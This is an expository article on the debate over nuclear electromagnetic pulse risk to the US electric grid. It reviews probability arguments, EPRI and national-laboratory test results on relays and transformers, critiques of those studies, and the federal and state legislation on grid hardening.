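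Butt overstated the odds as well. He wrote that a storm able to knock out a significant part of the American grid was "virtually guaranteed" within a few decades, but elsewhere he described the danger as a once-in-a-century storm. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has only about a 26 per cent chance of happening in thirty years. A weaker storm that blacks out one region, as in Quebec, is much more likely, but it would not be the disaster shown on his maps. His basic comparison still holds, because scientists can estimate how often great storms occur from a long record, whereas there have been no nuclear EMP attacks so far.

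By 2011 Disney had noticed that the campaigners were talking more about solar storms and less about terrorists with Scud missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Buzz About Electromagnetic Pulse Weapons* (2023) found that people still often framed the nuclear debate as a choice between two extremes, and that some administrations had concentrated on space weather and others on nuclear attack.

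### Arguments about people

Much of the criticism concerned the campaigners themselves. In *The Newt Bomb*, a New Republic article, Crowley (2009) called the EMP scenario "scientifically valid—if not strategically realistic" and granted that the Commission had a point, but much of the article was about the hawks who had adopted the cause and their hopes for missile defence. Schwellenbach devoted about half of *The Next Fake Threat* to Graham's business interests and connections. He accused Graham of breaking a House rule in 1999 by telling a committee that he had received no federal contracts when his company had won a share of one. The accusation, if true, is a good reason to check Graham's claims carefully, but it does not show that they were wrong.

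Critics could also be careless in citing experts. Fabius Maximus' *Renowned Physicists Cast Doubt on Gingrich's Far-Fetched Scenario about EMP weapons*, a 2011 blog post, cited Garwin in support of a sceptical paper by a researcher named Steinberger. But in the email it quotes, Garwin called the paper thoughtful and sound on "a cursory reading".

Advocates behaved no better than the critics. Radasky and Pry described the press criticism as political cartoons by people who were not competent to judge the Commission's work, and accused Butt of deliberately biasing his calculations. They wrote that he wanted to do nothing to protect the country, although he had recommended new equipment, spare transformers and training for emergency crews. They also said that the Commission had never advocated national missile defence, but Schwellenbach had reported in 2005 that Wood, then the Commission's acting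 chairman, confirmed that this was part of its advice on interception. Frank Gaffney, answering the *New York Times* in National Review (2011), complained that the newspaper had not mentioned the Commission and accused the newspaper's sources of hostility to missile defence. Appealing to the Commission's standing could not settle the matter, because the critics were disputing the Commission's own claims.

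### Multiplying the odds

Schwellenbach told Farley that a weapon designed for EMP had "a lot of points of failure". The same is true of the whole scenario, and a simple calculation shows why this matters. All the probabilities that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose that a catastrophe in the next ten years requires six things:

1. A hostile state or group has a nuclear warhead that fits a suitable missile.
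2. It decides to use the weapon against the United States despite the risk of retaliation.
3. It chooses EMP over an attack on a city or a military target.
4. The missile flies, nobody stops it, and the warhead explodes at the right height.
5. The pulse shuts down the grid over a large part of the country.
6. Repairs and outside help come too slowly to prevent mass deaths.

If each of the six has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is (½)⁶, which is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

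| Illustrative assumption | Chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| All six conditions at 50% | 1.6% |
| One condition raised to 90% | 2.8% |
| One condition lowered to 10% | 0.3% |
| One condition lowered to 1% | 0.03% |
| Three conditions certain, three at 50% | 12.5% |
| All six conditions at 90% | 53% |
| All six conditions at 10% | 0.0001% |

The second row uses Radasky and Pry's figure for a successful launch, but the total still does not quite double. A single very unlikely step has a much larger effect, so critics concentrated on the attacker's decisions in steps 2 and 3. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that a government with a warhead would use it this way, the total is tiny, however fragile the grid is.

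The method has a weakness that favours sceptics. If each step is given an even chance, listing more steps lowers the total. Splitting the launch into fuelling, flight and fusing, for example, would cut the total to a quarter of its previous value without adding any information about missiles. Leaving out other routes to the same disaster also makes the total too low. A hostile state with long-range missiles does not need the freighter, so its chance of success has to be added separately.

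Correlation between the steps can change the result even more. The calculation is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but people often judge each step in isolation. A government that had decided on an EMP attack would probably have chosen a suitable weapon, tested its missile and studied the American grid. If the first condition still has an even chance, but each of the other five has an 80 per cent chance once it holds, the total rises to about 16 per cent, ten times the original figure. Correlation can also lower the total, since a desperate regime might be more willing to attack but also more likely to have a crude weapon.

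The calculation is even weaker if the adversary is patient, because it can keep working on its warhead and missile until both are ready, and wait for a crisis in which it has little to lose. If patience made the first, third and fourth conditions certain, the combined probability would be 12.5 per cent. Even if nothing improves, a 1.6 per cent chance in each decade comes to about 7.6 per cent over fifty years. But waiting does not remove the threat of retaliation, and it gives the defender time to protect the grid.

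Radasky and Pry argued that the country should protect itself against EMP regardless of how likely an attack was, and that this protection should not have to compete for money with protection against other disasters. Stewart replied that such protections always compete, because money spent on hardening cannot be spent on port security, which he thought a better defence against nuclear terrorism.

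Which of them is right depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose, again for illustration, that it would kill 10 million people and that the $2 billion Pry quoted for protecting the grid would prevent it entirely. If the probability were 1 in 64, the money would save about 156,000 lives on average, at roughly $13,000 each, far less than safety regulators are willing to spend to save a life. If it were one in a million, the money would save ten lives on average, at $200 million each, and would be better spent on Stewart's ports.

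## What did engineering studies find about a long national blackout?

Engineers can study the last two steps in that calculation, the collapse of the grid and the failure to restore it in time. In April 2016 EPRI, the utilities' research institute, began a three-year programme that became the main public test of the campaign's central claim, that one weapon could leave the whole country without power for a year or more.

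Much of that claim rested on transformers. EPRI Journal (2017) traced many of the worst scenarios, including long blackouts, to the damage E3 might do to transformers. A large transformer can take a year to replace, so a country that lost hundreds at once might be without power for a long time. Utilities also had a practical reason to pay for the research, because some people wanted them to protect substations the way the armed forces protect key sites. Randy Horton, who led the programme, explained in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that the military measures were very costly and not designed for substations. The utilities wanted to know what a pulse would do before regulators made them buy protection.

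### Testing equipment and modelling the grid

Sixty-three utilities took part, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Department of Energy and the three nuclear weapons laboratories collaborated. Los Alamos supplied the main scenario, in which a one-megaton weapon explodes 200 kilometres up.

To study E1, EPRI's engineers calculated the voltages that the pulse would induce in power lines and in the cables that run into a substation's control building. Then, at laboratories in Charlotte and Knoxville, they measured how much the equipment could withstand. In some tests they exposed a device to the field, and in others they injected a surge directly into its wiring. They counted a device as damaged or disrupted if the calculated stress exceeded its measured strength.

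The studies focused on the digital protective relay, a small computer that detects a fault on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open. Without working relays, a utility cannot safely run its lines.

E3 acts on the network as a whole, so the engineers studied it by simulation. The mainland United States has three large power networks that operate largely independently: the Eastern, Western and Texas Interconnections. EPRI modelled a single explosion above each of 11 places and calculated the currents in the lines, how much transformers would heat up, and how generators and customers' equipment would respond.

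### Relays, voltage and transformers

Most relays survived direct exposure to the E1 field, but surges arriving through their cables could disable them. Horton reported in June 2019 that relays had failed at lower voltages than expected and that cables had picked up more voltage than expected. With a peak field of 25 kV/m, about 5 per cent of an interconnection's line terminals (the points where transmission lines end at substations) could have a damaged or disrupted relay. At 50 kV/m, about 15 per cent could. The failures could be spread across an entire interconnection.

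EPRI did not find that E1 alone would immediately black out an interconnection, but its evidence was limited. According to the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report*, the engineers randomly selected 1 per cent of about 21,500 affected terminals and simulated all 215 tripping at once. The simulated grid stayed stable. EPRI acknowledged that one simulation was not conclusive and that nobody knew how damaged relays would behave.

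The E3 results came out in stages. In February 2017, EPRI (2017) announced that a single burst would put only a limited number of large transformers at risk of overheating, but said the effect on the whole system needed more study. That December, EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (2017) examined the effect on voltage. E3 currents saturate the iron cores of transformers, which then draw extra reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that keeps voltage up. If too many transformers do this at once, the voltage collapses too quickly for operators to intervene.

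In five of the 11 cases, the model indicated a collapse covering several states or more, but less than the whole Eastern or Western Interconnection. In two others, a collapse was possible within an area the size of a state or smaller, and none of the 11 cases produced a national failure.

All 11 explosions cut off many generators and customers over a large area, including those that did not cause a regional blackout. In those cases, automatic controls would have had to keep the grid's frequency steady after the simulation ended at 112 seconds. E1 might already have damaged those controls, but the 2017 model did not include E1. More than five of the explosions, and possibly all 11, could therefore cause a regional blackout.

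In April 2019, EPRI (2019) concluded that the combined pulses could cause a regional blackout but not a national one. It found that recovery would take about as long as after other large power failures, "provided that mitigations specific to the initial pulse are deployed". Horton said the findings did not support the belief that EMP could cause national blackouts lasting for years. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, put the number of large transformers at risk at 3 to 21 in *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, its talking points for the report's release.

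Utilities had barely begun to install the mitigations on which EPRI's conclusion depended. *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* reported that 19 substations were taking part in EPRI's trials of E1 protection by November 2020, and that only one of the trials, run by CenterPoint Energy of Houston, was complete. It also warned that E1 damage to electronics could significantly slow recovery. EPRI had therefore shown only that a hardened transmission grid would probably recover normally from one burst, not that the existing grid would.

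### The parts nobody had tested

The 2019 study covered high-voltage transmission. It left out power stations, the local lines that serve homes, customers' own equipment, and the gas, water and telecommunications systems that the grid needs or supplies. Horton was frank about this in EPRI Journal: "we don't want people to conclude that EPRI has solved the HEMP problem". (HEMP is the engineers' abbreviation for a high-altitude pulse.)

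Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that EPRI had found the effects on transmission substations did not include long blackouts, national grid failure or mass casualties. Horton told the site that other reports predicted the deaths of nine in ten Americans and that EPRI's research "didn't show that". This was true, but EPRI had studied relays and transformers, not casualties, so its research could neither confirm nor rule out such a death toll.

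Later work on the missing parts has mostly been less reassuring than the transmission results. In 2021 EPRI planned a two-year project on local networks, described in *Assessment and Mitigation of High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Impacts on Distribution Systems*. EPRI's preliminary research suggested that E1 could damage or disrupt electronics and insulation on these networks over a wide area. Local lines have weaker insulation than transmission lines, so it was an open question whether E2 could also damage them, though EPRI had ruled it out as a danger to transmission.

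Power stations also look vulnerable. *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (Rooney, Bollen and colleagues, 2020) describes tests for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in which researchers injected surges into one manufacturer's power-plant control equipment. The equipment failed at currents between a tenth and a third of the military test level. The researchers had tested only one of four planned models by then, and the military levels are deliberately severe, so the laboratory failures do not mean that every plant would fail in an attack.

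Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Study probes risks to power plants from electromagnetic pulse* describes how researchers measured ordinary radio, television and mobile-phone signals leaking into buildings and equipment at a hydroelectric plant and on the laboratory's campus. They used the readings to check computer models of a much stronger pulse. DaHan Liao, who led the work, reported "more vulnerabilities than we expected", especially in exposed equipment outside the plant buildings. Liao was particularly concerned about hydroelectric plants because engineers usually start them first after a wide blackout and use their power to restart other plants.

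A blackout that begins with little permanent damage could therefore still last a long time if the plants needed for a restart cannot run. EPRI recognised the problem and by 2020 was testing controls for these plants on behalf of the Department of Energy.

### Would a stronger field change the answer?

The fullest criticism of the 2019 study was a review by the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF), the Air Force group. OTH Journal, which published a version of the review, reports that nearly 200 people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry attended the meeting where it began. The group was not wholly separate from Pry and the EMP Commission. James Woolsey, Pry's regular co-author, co-wrote the EDTF's main report that year, and the review recommends the commission's findings as the most accurate available.

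The EDTF's best-known objection was that EPRI's peak E3 fields, 24 and 35 volts per kilometre, were lower than the Commission's 85 and so hid the danger to transformers. It also pointed out that the explosions in EPRI's scenarios, at 200 and 400 kilometres, were too high to produce the strongest E3 field, which comes from a burst at about 150 kilometres.

EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) partly tests this objection. By then the Department of Energy had published its own peak fields, 25 volts per kilometre for existing threats and 50 for possible future ones. EPRI combined these peaks with the Commission's map of how the field varies from place to place, then applied both the new field and the Los Alamos field to 89 models of transformer heating instead of the earlier five. At the worst location, the new field put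 eight transformers at risk, compared with 49 for the Los Alamos field, even though the new field's peak was more than 40 per cent higher.

This is because the strongest part of the new field covers only about 1,000 square kilometres, and the field weakens quickly beyond it. The Los Alamos field has a lower peak but is strong over a much larger area. Comparing only the peaks, which made up much of the argument in 2019, is therefore a poor way to estimate how many transformers would fail.

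EPRI did not model the Commission's peak field of 85 volts per kilometre. On the Commission's map, that peak would make the field 70 per cent stronger everywhere than in the case that endangered eight transformers. The number of endangered transformers could rise by more than 70 per cent, because many may be just below their temperature limit, but it would have to rise more than twelvefold to pass 100. If the Los Alamos field were raised to 85 volts per kilometre everywhere, the count could plausibly rise from 49 to hundreds. But that scenario would combine the Commission's peak with a much wider field than the Commission had mapped, and neither body proposed it.

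The EDTF also distrusted the transformer results because EPRI considered only overheating, when the currents can also strain windings and break down insulation. Solar storms, which produce much weaker fields, have damaged transformers. George Baker, a former adviser to the Commission, called EPRI's conclusions "premature" in a statement from Resilient Societies (2019), a group that campaigns for grid protection, because EPRI had not tested high-voltage transformers at realistic levels. Both are fair criticisms of a result that depends on models.

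EPRI answered the comparison with geomagnetic storms by arguing that E3 ends too soon to heat a large transformer all the way through. The EDTF replied that a storm's strongest currents also come in short bursts at any one place. But a storm can deliver many such bursts over hours or days, unlike a single nuclear explosion.

The EDTF also objected that E3 currents could stop circuit breakers from opening, so transformers might stay connected and burn. This would not raise EPRI's estimate, because EPRI's 2022 calculation already assumed that the grid stayed up throughout the pulse, which is the worst case for heating.

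A stronger E3 field would matter more for the size of the blackout. The five regional collapses in the 2017 voltage study came from a peak field of 24 volts per kilometre. When EPRI adopted the stronger Los Alamos field, it had time to repeat the study for only two of the 11 locations. It chose two that had seemed unlikely to collapse, so that a collapse would show the new field was more severe. This was a reasonable test of the field but a poor way to measure the largest possible blackout. At 85 volts per kilometre, more of the 11 explosions would probably cause a collapse, and one might bring down a whole interconnection.

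### More broken relays

The EDTF also thought EPRI had chosen too high a burst altitude for E1. Exploding the weapon at 75 kilometres instead of 200 would make the peak field nearly three times as strong but, by simple geometry, expose less than two-fifths of the area. EPRI's harsher case, at 50 kV/m, had also doubled the Los Alamos field without shrinking the area. EPRI's results do not cover a Super-EMP weapon, which, if one exists, could exceed that level.

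The disagreement about relays is more serious. In tests for the Commission, which Metatech reported in 2003, engineers saw malfunctions and some damage when they injected 3 to 5 kilovolts. In EPRI's tests, problems started at 15 kilovolts. EPRI did not name the models it had tested or estimate how common each one was, so outsiders could not tell which result better represented the grid.

The difference could greatly change the result. Doubling the field, which roughly doubles the voltage reaching a relay, raised the share of affected terminals from 5 to 15 per cent. If every relay failed at a third of the voltage EPRI assumed, the effect would be like tripling the field, and more than 15 per cent of terminals would be affected even at the weaker field.

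In a government study, Rooney and colleagues tested relays from three manufacturers. All three models survived fields above 70 kV/m without damage, though one unit's display froze. But all three were vulnerable when the team injected surges at military test levels into unprotected relays. This agrees with EPRI's finding that the danger comes through the cables.

Sandia National Laboratories' *HEMP Testing of Substation Yard Circuit Breaker Control and Protective Relay Circuits* (2020) is more reassuring. The researchers injected the pulse into a cable like those in a substation yard, and it weakened greatly before it reached the relay. Nothing broke or malfunctioned below 180 kilovolts, far more than they expected an attack to induce. They tested only two relays, both from Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, whose employees co-wrote the paper. The 180 kilovolts also can't be compared directly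 with the Commission's 3 to 5, because the test setups differed. Still, the result suggests that a substation's wiring protects its relays more than tests on bare terminals imply.

### From broken relays to a national blackout

Even 5 per cent of terminals is a large number, and the EDTF objected to calling such a loss "moderate". The north-eastern blackout of 2003 cut off more than 70,000 megawatts of demand. In EPRI's model, a nuclear attack on the same interconnection cut off 27,870 megawatts, about 40 per cent as much. The EDTF called this result "optimistic in the extreme", because thousands of relays might fail at once and operators might lose the computers they would use to respond.

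In The Washington Times (2017), Graham and Pry took up Radasky and Pry's 2010 argument about cascading failures and added more examples, including a 2012 blackout that left 670 million people in India without power. They wrote that after a nuclear EMP attack, "a widespread protracted blackout is inevitable".

Their examples are good evidence that a blackout can spread a long way, which is a reason to doubt any precise boundary in EPRI's model. But the examples, like the 2003 blackout, do little to show that a blackout would last a long time. An attack would break more equipment, but Graham and Pry needed to show how much longer the repairs would take.

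Rooney and colleagues also found reason to doubt that thousands of healthy relays would disconnect their lines by mistake. A typical relay filters out very short signals. The one they tested did not trip during a strong surge that lasted about 4 milliseconds, and it tripped reliably only when the surge lasted slightly longer. E1 ends far sooner, so a relay that survives it should keep its line in service. A damaged relay might behave unpredictably, and could leave its line unprotected when E3 arrives. EPRI's one simulation could not rule out a cascade.

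*Modeling Framework for Bulk Electric Grid Impacts from HEMP E1 and E3*, a study for Sandia, describes simulating the two pulses together as highly conservative, because the same explosion does not produce the strongest E1 and the strongest E3, and the two may overlap only slightly. A scenario that uses the maximum of both describes a worse attack than one weapon could deliver.

A national blackout becomes quite plausible if an attacker uses several weapons instead of one. The EDTF rightly noted that EPRI had assumed a single burst. With more, an attacker could cover the areas where one pulse is weak, bring down several regions together, or strike again after utilities had used up their spare relays. This objection changes the result more than any dispute over field strength, but it does not support the campaign's original warning about one missile fired from a freighter. The attacker would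 have to be a state with several suitable warheads and missiles, such as Russia or China.

### How long would repairs take?

The EDTF's strongest argument was that EPRI had not worked out how many spare relays utilities held for repairs, how quickly manufacturers could supply more, or who would program and install them. Technicians might have no fuel or working telephones, and some might stay home to look after their families.

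Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3,000 relays failed. If 300 teams each replaced one a day, they would finish in ten days. If shortages of people, parts or fuel left only 30 teams, the work would take 100 days. Engineers could restore some power before replacing every relay, but cities might have to wait a dangerously long time for their turn.

Neither EPRI nor the EDTF calculated how long an unprotected grid would take to recover. Everything they found is consistent with a blackout of several weeks over a large region, and a longer one is possible if many power stations also fail. The case for a blackout of a year or more is weaker, because one that long would require either the loss of hundreds of large transformers, which is unlikely according to EPRI's models, or a breakdown of society so complete that nobody could carry out smaller repairs. The Commission and its supporters described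 such a breakdown, but no one has modelled it.

The same research supports the Commission's old argument that utilities could reduce the danger at a modest cost. Rooney and colleagues fitted surge protectors to ordinary equipment racks without building shielded enclosures. Two of the three relay models then survived the highest military test level, and the third withstood more than five times as much current as before. The method is less certain than full military hardening, but the researchers recommended it to power companies as cheaper and almost sufficient.

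### Did the utilities' money matter?

Graham and Pry called EPRI's work "junk science" produced to help utilities avoid regulation. The EDTF was more polite, but reported that some of its experts thought EPRI had a history of finding plausible scientific reasons for policies the industry preferred. The Secure the Grid Coalition's *EPRI EMP Report: Selling Snake Oil to America* quoted Horton's testimony that EPRI's members represented about 90 per cent of the electricity generated and delivered in the country, and that utilities were paying for the project.

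The conflict of interest is real, since utilities could not be sure of recovering the cost of any required protection from customers. In its 2019 talking points, their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, used the results to support this financial interest and also argued that protecting the country from war was the job of the armed forces and intelligence services, not of individual companies.

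The funding may have influenced what EPRI studied. The EDTF suggested that EPRI started with transmission because federal rules made it easier for companies to recover costs there. The funding may also have influenced how EPRI presented its results, since the press release put the finding of no national failure ahead of the warning that normal recovery depended on new protection.

The measurements show less sign of bias. EPRI reported that relays were weaker than expected and that substations needed protection, findings that do not help utilities avoid spending. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which does not depend on utilities, also found that unprotected relays were vulnerable to surges through their cables. The EDTF itself acknowledged that some of the agency's results were consistent with EPRI's, and it praised EPRI's relay tests. EPRI's funding from utilities is a good reason to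 read the summaries sceptically and to have someone else test the models. But it is not enough reason to dismiss the transformer results, which were even lower when EPRI used the Commission's own map of the field.

### What each side can claim

The evidence that a single weapon would cause a regional, recoverable blackout is stronger than the evidence that it would cause a national, lasting one. However, the region could be an entire interconnection, which in the east is home to well over 100 million people, and recovery could take weeks or longer on a grid without protection.

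EPRI's 2019 report was the most detailed public study up to then, and the utilities could fairly claim that it did not support predictions of a national blackout lasting a year. They could not claim that the grid would keep working through an attack or that power would soon be restored. Campaigners could point out that the industry's own engineers had confirmed E1 as a danger to substations across a huge area, and that the study had left out much of the grid, but they had no basis for calling a long blackout inevitable.

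The evidence since then is mixed. The utilities can cite the 2022 transformer study, Sandia's relay tests, and the Department of Energy's two E3 values, which are both well below the Commission's 85 volts per kilometre. Later researchers found weaknesses in power stations and local networks, which the campaigners can cite along with how few substations had protection when EPRI reported on its trials.

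Research has not settled the question in either side's favor. *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* (2023) used artificial models of the grid to look for simple ways to predict the damage. In 2024, Sandia, Los Alamos, Texas A&M University and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, were developing a fuller simulation of E1 and E3. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024), a paper from that project, describes the extent of the American grid's vulnerability as "not well known".

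In November 2025 the Secure the Grid Coalition was still citing the EDTF, this time to accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power stations, of making dangerous assumptions about how well transformers would survive. The campaigners would now have a stronger case on nuclear EMP if they talked less about transformers and more about relays, plant controls and the crews needed to replace that equipment.

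## Which laws did the campaign seek in Congress and the states?

The campaigners wanted lawmakers to make utilities protect their equipment, but federal regulators could do so only indirectly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), in which utilities have strong influence, writes the reliability standards for the bulk power system, the high-voltage network of power stations and transmission lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself. The campaign's allies in Congress tried to give FERC more power, while its allies in the states tried to act without waiting for FERC or NERC.

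### The bills that would have bound utilities

The strongest bill, the GRID Act, passed the House by voice vote in June 2010 but did not pass the Senate. Sponsored by the Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey and printed in the Congressional Record as *Grid Reliability and Infrastructure Defense Act* (2010), it would have given FERC two new powers. If the president warned of an imminent threat to the grid, FERC could order emergency measures, without a hearing if necessary. It could also order utilities to fix any weakness it found to cyberattack or EMP that NERC's standards did not adequately address.

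The GRID Act was firmer about solar storms than about EMP. It would have given FERC a year to order NERC to write two sets of standards, one to protect against any "reasonably foreseeable" solar storm and one to make owners of large transformers arrange for enough spares. Both had to balance risk against cost. For EMP, the bill set no such deadline and did not directly require utilities to harden the grid against a nuclear weapon, because FERC would first have had to identify a weakness.

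FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, described the House debate as a "somewhat jarring mix of prudent anticipation and extravagant doomsday warnings". One speaker brought up *The Road*, a novel about survivors of an apocalypse. In September the Senate energy committee replaced the whole House text with its own (U.S. Senate, *Grid Reliability and Infrastructure Defense Act*, 2010). The bill then died in the full Senate, and Greentech Media blamed "election-year grandstanding" in *Cyber Attacks, Attacks on the Grid, Electromagnetic Pulses*. The utilities' trade associations had a more lasting objection. They would accept federal orders in an emergency but wanted NERC's process to handle everything else.

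Trent Franks introduced the SHIELD Act in 2011 and again, with Yvette Clarke, in 2013. The bill focused on EMP and solar storms and kept binding federal requirements, but it never left the House energy committee. Markey, by then a senator, and Henry Waxman also reintroduced the GRID Act, according to Power Magazine's *New House, Senate Bills Allow FERC To Protect Grid From Threats*.

Two parts of the GRID Act took effect by other means. In May 2013 FERC used its existing powers to order standards for solar storms, and in December 2015 Congress gave the energy secretary emergency powers over the grid that also cover EMP. The provision for making utilities install lasting protection against EMP failed.

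### What Congress passed instead

The Critical Infrastructure Protection Act, another of Franks's bills, placed duties on the Department of Homeland Security but not on utilities. The House passed it in November 2015. Chemical Facility Security News (2016) reported that the Senate homeland security committee's version replaced a single definition of "EM Threat" with separate definitions of EMP and geomagnetic disturbance (GMD), the regulators' term for a geomagnetic storm. Much of the bill became law in December 2016 as part of the defence act for fiscal 2017.

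The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *EMP and GMD mitigation research and development*, requires the department to conduct research "to the extent practicable". The department must compare EMP with the other hazards facing the grid, as critics had long wanted. It must also identify the utilities most at risk, study devices that keep slow currents out of transformers, and examine whether an alert could reach grid operators within milliseconds of a high-altitude explosion.

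The defence act for fiscal 2020 added deadlines for FEMA, which had to write response and recovery plans by June 2020 and hold a national exercise by that December. The act also requires several departments to assess the risk every four years and brief Congress on it until 2032. It allowed the energy secretary to publish voluntary benchmarks for the strength of a pulse, but left NERC's and FERC's authority over standards unchanged.

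| Measure | What agencies would do | What utilities would have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID Act, 2010 | Find weaknesses, issue orders, approve standards | Obey the orders and meet the standards | Passed the House only |
| SHIELD Act, 2011 and 2013 | Oversee protection against EMP and solar storms | Meet binding requirements | Died in committee |
| Defence act for fiscal 2017 | Research | Nothing | Law |
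| Defence act for fiscal 2020 | Plan, hold an exercise, assess risks | Nothing | Law |

### Maine goes first

States regulate what utilities charge households and usually decide where power lines can go, so campaigners blocked in Congress could reasonably turn to state legislatures. Andrea Boland, the Democrat who sponsored Maine's bill, argued in the emergency-planning journal Domestic Preparedness that if Congress was too conflicted to act, the states must. She was already known for her work on radiation from mobile phones and smart meters, and took up EMP at her scientific adviser's suggestion. Peter Vincent Pry and Roscoe Bartlett's office introduced politicians to the experts she needed.

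Boland's original bill, *An Act To Secure the Safety of Electrical Power Transmission Lines* (2013), would have required anyone who wanted to build a new line to describe how the design would protect the system from EMP and solar storms. The bill also dealt with the ordinary electromagnetic fields around power lines, which are a separate issue.

National experts came to Maine to testify at the hearing in February 2013. By Boland's account, they were persuasive and the utilities' lobbyists could not answer key questions. The lobbyists said the event was improbable, their companies had other priorities and they already followed NERC's standards. The committee then changed the bill to call for a study. The amended bill passed unanimously in the House and by 32 votes to 3 in the Senate, and became law without the governor's signature that June. Boland called it the first EMP law in the nation,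 but it gave new duties only to the state's utility regulator.

The Maine Public Utilities Commission first responded in its *Report to the Legislature Pursuant to Resolves 2013, Chapter 45* (2014). It received comments from James Woolsey, the Center for Security Policy, Pry's deputy Cynthia Ayers, and Emprimus, a Minnesota company that sells devices for blocking slow currents. Central Maine Power, the state's largest utility, listed 85 solar storms since 1991, 13 of them severe. The records showed no damage to transmission equipment in Maine from any of them.

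The utilities asked the state to wait for federal standards. Companies in New England share the cost of transmission projects that the region needs, and the utilities argued that if Maine required more than NERC did, the regional grid operator might leave Maine's customers to pay the whole bill. Bangor Hydro added that uncoordinated protection in Maine could worsen the problem in New Hampshire, whose grid already looked more vulnerable.

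The cost of monitoring was unclear. Resilient Societies, which campaigns for grid protection, thought a current monitor cost $10,000, while Central Maine Power expected to pay $200,000 to monitor each site. The commission suggested a follow-up study, and its *Follow Up Report Regarding Geomagnetic Disturbances (GMD) and Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2015) says that the utility led the study and Emprimus ran a parallel analysis.

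### A low price and a one-vote defeat

In *2014 Maine GMD/EMP Impacts Assessment*, the utility's engineer, Michlig, calculated how much current would flow through Maine's largest transformers in electric fields of different strengths. At 4.53 volts per kilometre, NERC's figure for a once-in-a-century storm in Maine, no transformer exceeded the current level at which NERC advises engineers to check for overheating. At 14 volts per kilometre, seven did, and blocking devices for them would cost $2.8 million. At 29 volts per kilometre, which the study group used to represent E3, nine did, and the devices would cost $3.6 million.

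The group assumed 20 volts per kilometre for a once-in-a-century storm, more than four times NERC's figure. Whether Maine should spend $2.8 million or nothing therefore depended on which estimate legislators accepted. Boland complained that NERC had used data from another country to get the answer it wanted. But Michlig had also priced protection against much larger storms, so legislators did not have to rely on NERC's estimate.

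Monitors, new relays and better switches for voltage equipment raised the total to $46.4 million. About $20 million of that would replace older relays with digital ones, which work better with the distorted current that a solar storm causes. The study did not simulate E1, which EPRI later found could disable digital relays. Without surge protection for the new relays, the state could have spent that $20 million on protection against solar storms and become more vulnerable to a nuclear pulse.

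| What the money would buy in Maine | Who gave the figure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking devices for 14 to 16 transformers | Resilient Societies | $5–6 million |
| E1 protection for utility control rooms | Resilient Societies | about $25 million |
| "Robust EMP hardening" of a typical state | Woolsey | $40 million, less in a small state |
| Blocking devices, depending on the storm | Michlig | $0–3.6 million |
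| Every measure in the utility's study | Michlig | $46.4 million |

Emprimus, which sold the blocking devices, predicted lower voltages in a storm than did the utility that would have to install them, partly because Emprimus assumed that voltage-control equipment would be stuck in one position. But both companies agreed that transformers could overheat at 14 volts per kilometre or more, and both used a price of $400,000 per device, including installation.

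In 2015 State Senator David Miramant, an airline pilot, introduced a bill in the Maine Legislature, *SP0496, LD 1363*, that would have required the regulator to order protection against both EMP and solar storms by July 2016. The required measures included blocking devices, spare transformers and protection for control systems. Utilities could have charged customers for the protection, but not for the cost of a failure that happened despite it.

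Seven members of the energy committee wanted to reject the bill, and five preferred a compromise. The Maine Senate's *Committee Amendment "A" to S.P. 496, L.D. 1363* set out that compromise, which dropped EMP and the rule about the cost of failures. It would have required utilities to protect their 345-kilovolt transformers, the largest in the state, from severe solar storms by the end of 2020.

In a short debate on 10 June (Maine Senate, 2015), Miramant said that a manufacturer had offered to halve its price and protect all 15 large transformers for $2.3 million. He was not asking for protection from a nuclear attack: "We're not worried about that right now." Another supporter, James Dill, said that replacing the transformers would cost $150 million. David Woodsome, the committee's Senate chairman, accepted that there was a potential problem but considered it a national one, and asked whether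 Maine's customers should be the first to pay for it.

The Senate rejected the bill by 18 votes to 17, with all the Democrats and two Republicans on the losing side. The House then accepted the compromise and insisted on it. The bill died on 16 June because the two chambers could not agree, according to the Maine Law and Legislative Reference Library's *LD 1363 / SP0496*. Another legislator's bill, *An Act To Implement Electric Grid Reliability Recommendations* (Maine Legislature, 2017), proposed carrying out Emprimus's recommendations.

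Boland later wrote in the Press Herald that experts gave a severe solar storm a 100 per cent probability, while Woodsome had said 1 per cent. Neither figure means much without a time period. A storm with a 1 per cent chance each year is almost certain to occur eventually, so both could have been right.

### Arizona, Virginia and Texas

Other states also avoided giving orders to utilities. Arizona passed a law in 2014 that required its emergency managers to recommend what food, water and medical supplies people should store in case of an EMP attack. That same year, Virginia's legislature ordered a study of EMP and solar storms.

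Texas had the least reason to wait for anyone else to act, because most of the state has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and state regulators control what its transmission companies charge. In 2019 legislators set up a three-member Texas Electric Grid Security Council, but Security Magazine's *Texas Passes Grid Protection Bills to Enhance Cybersecurity* shows that the council's main concern was hacking. Bob Hall, a Republican state senator who has called obstructing grid protection treason, wanted a larger commission that would also deal with EMP. A similar bill of his failed in 2023.

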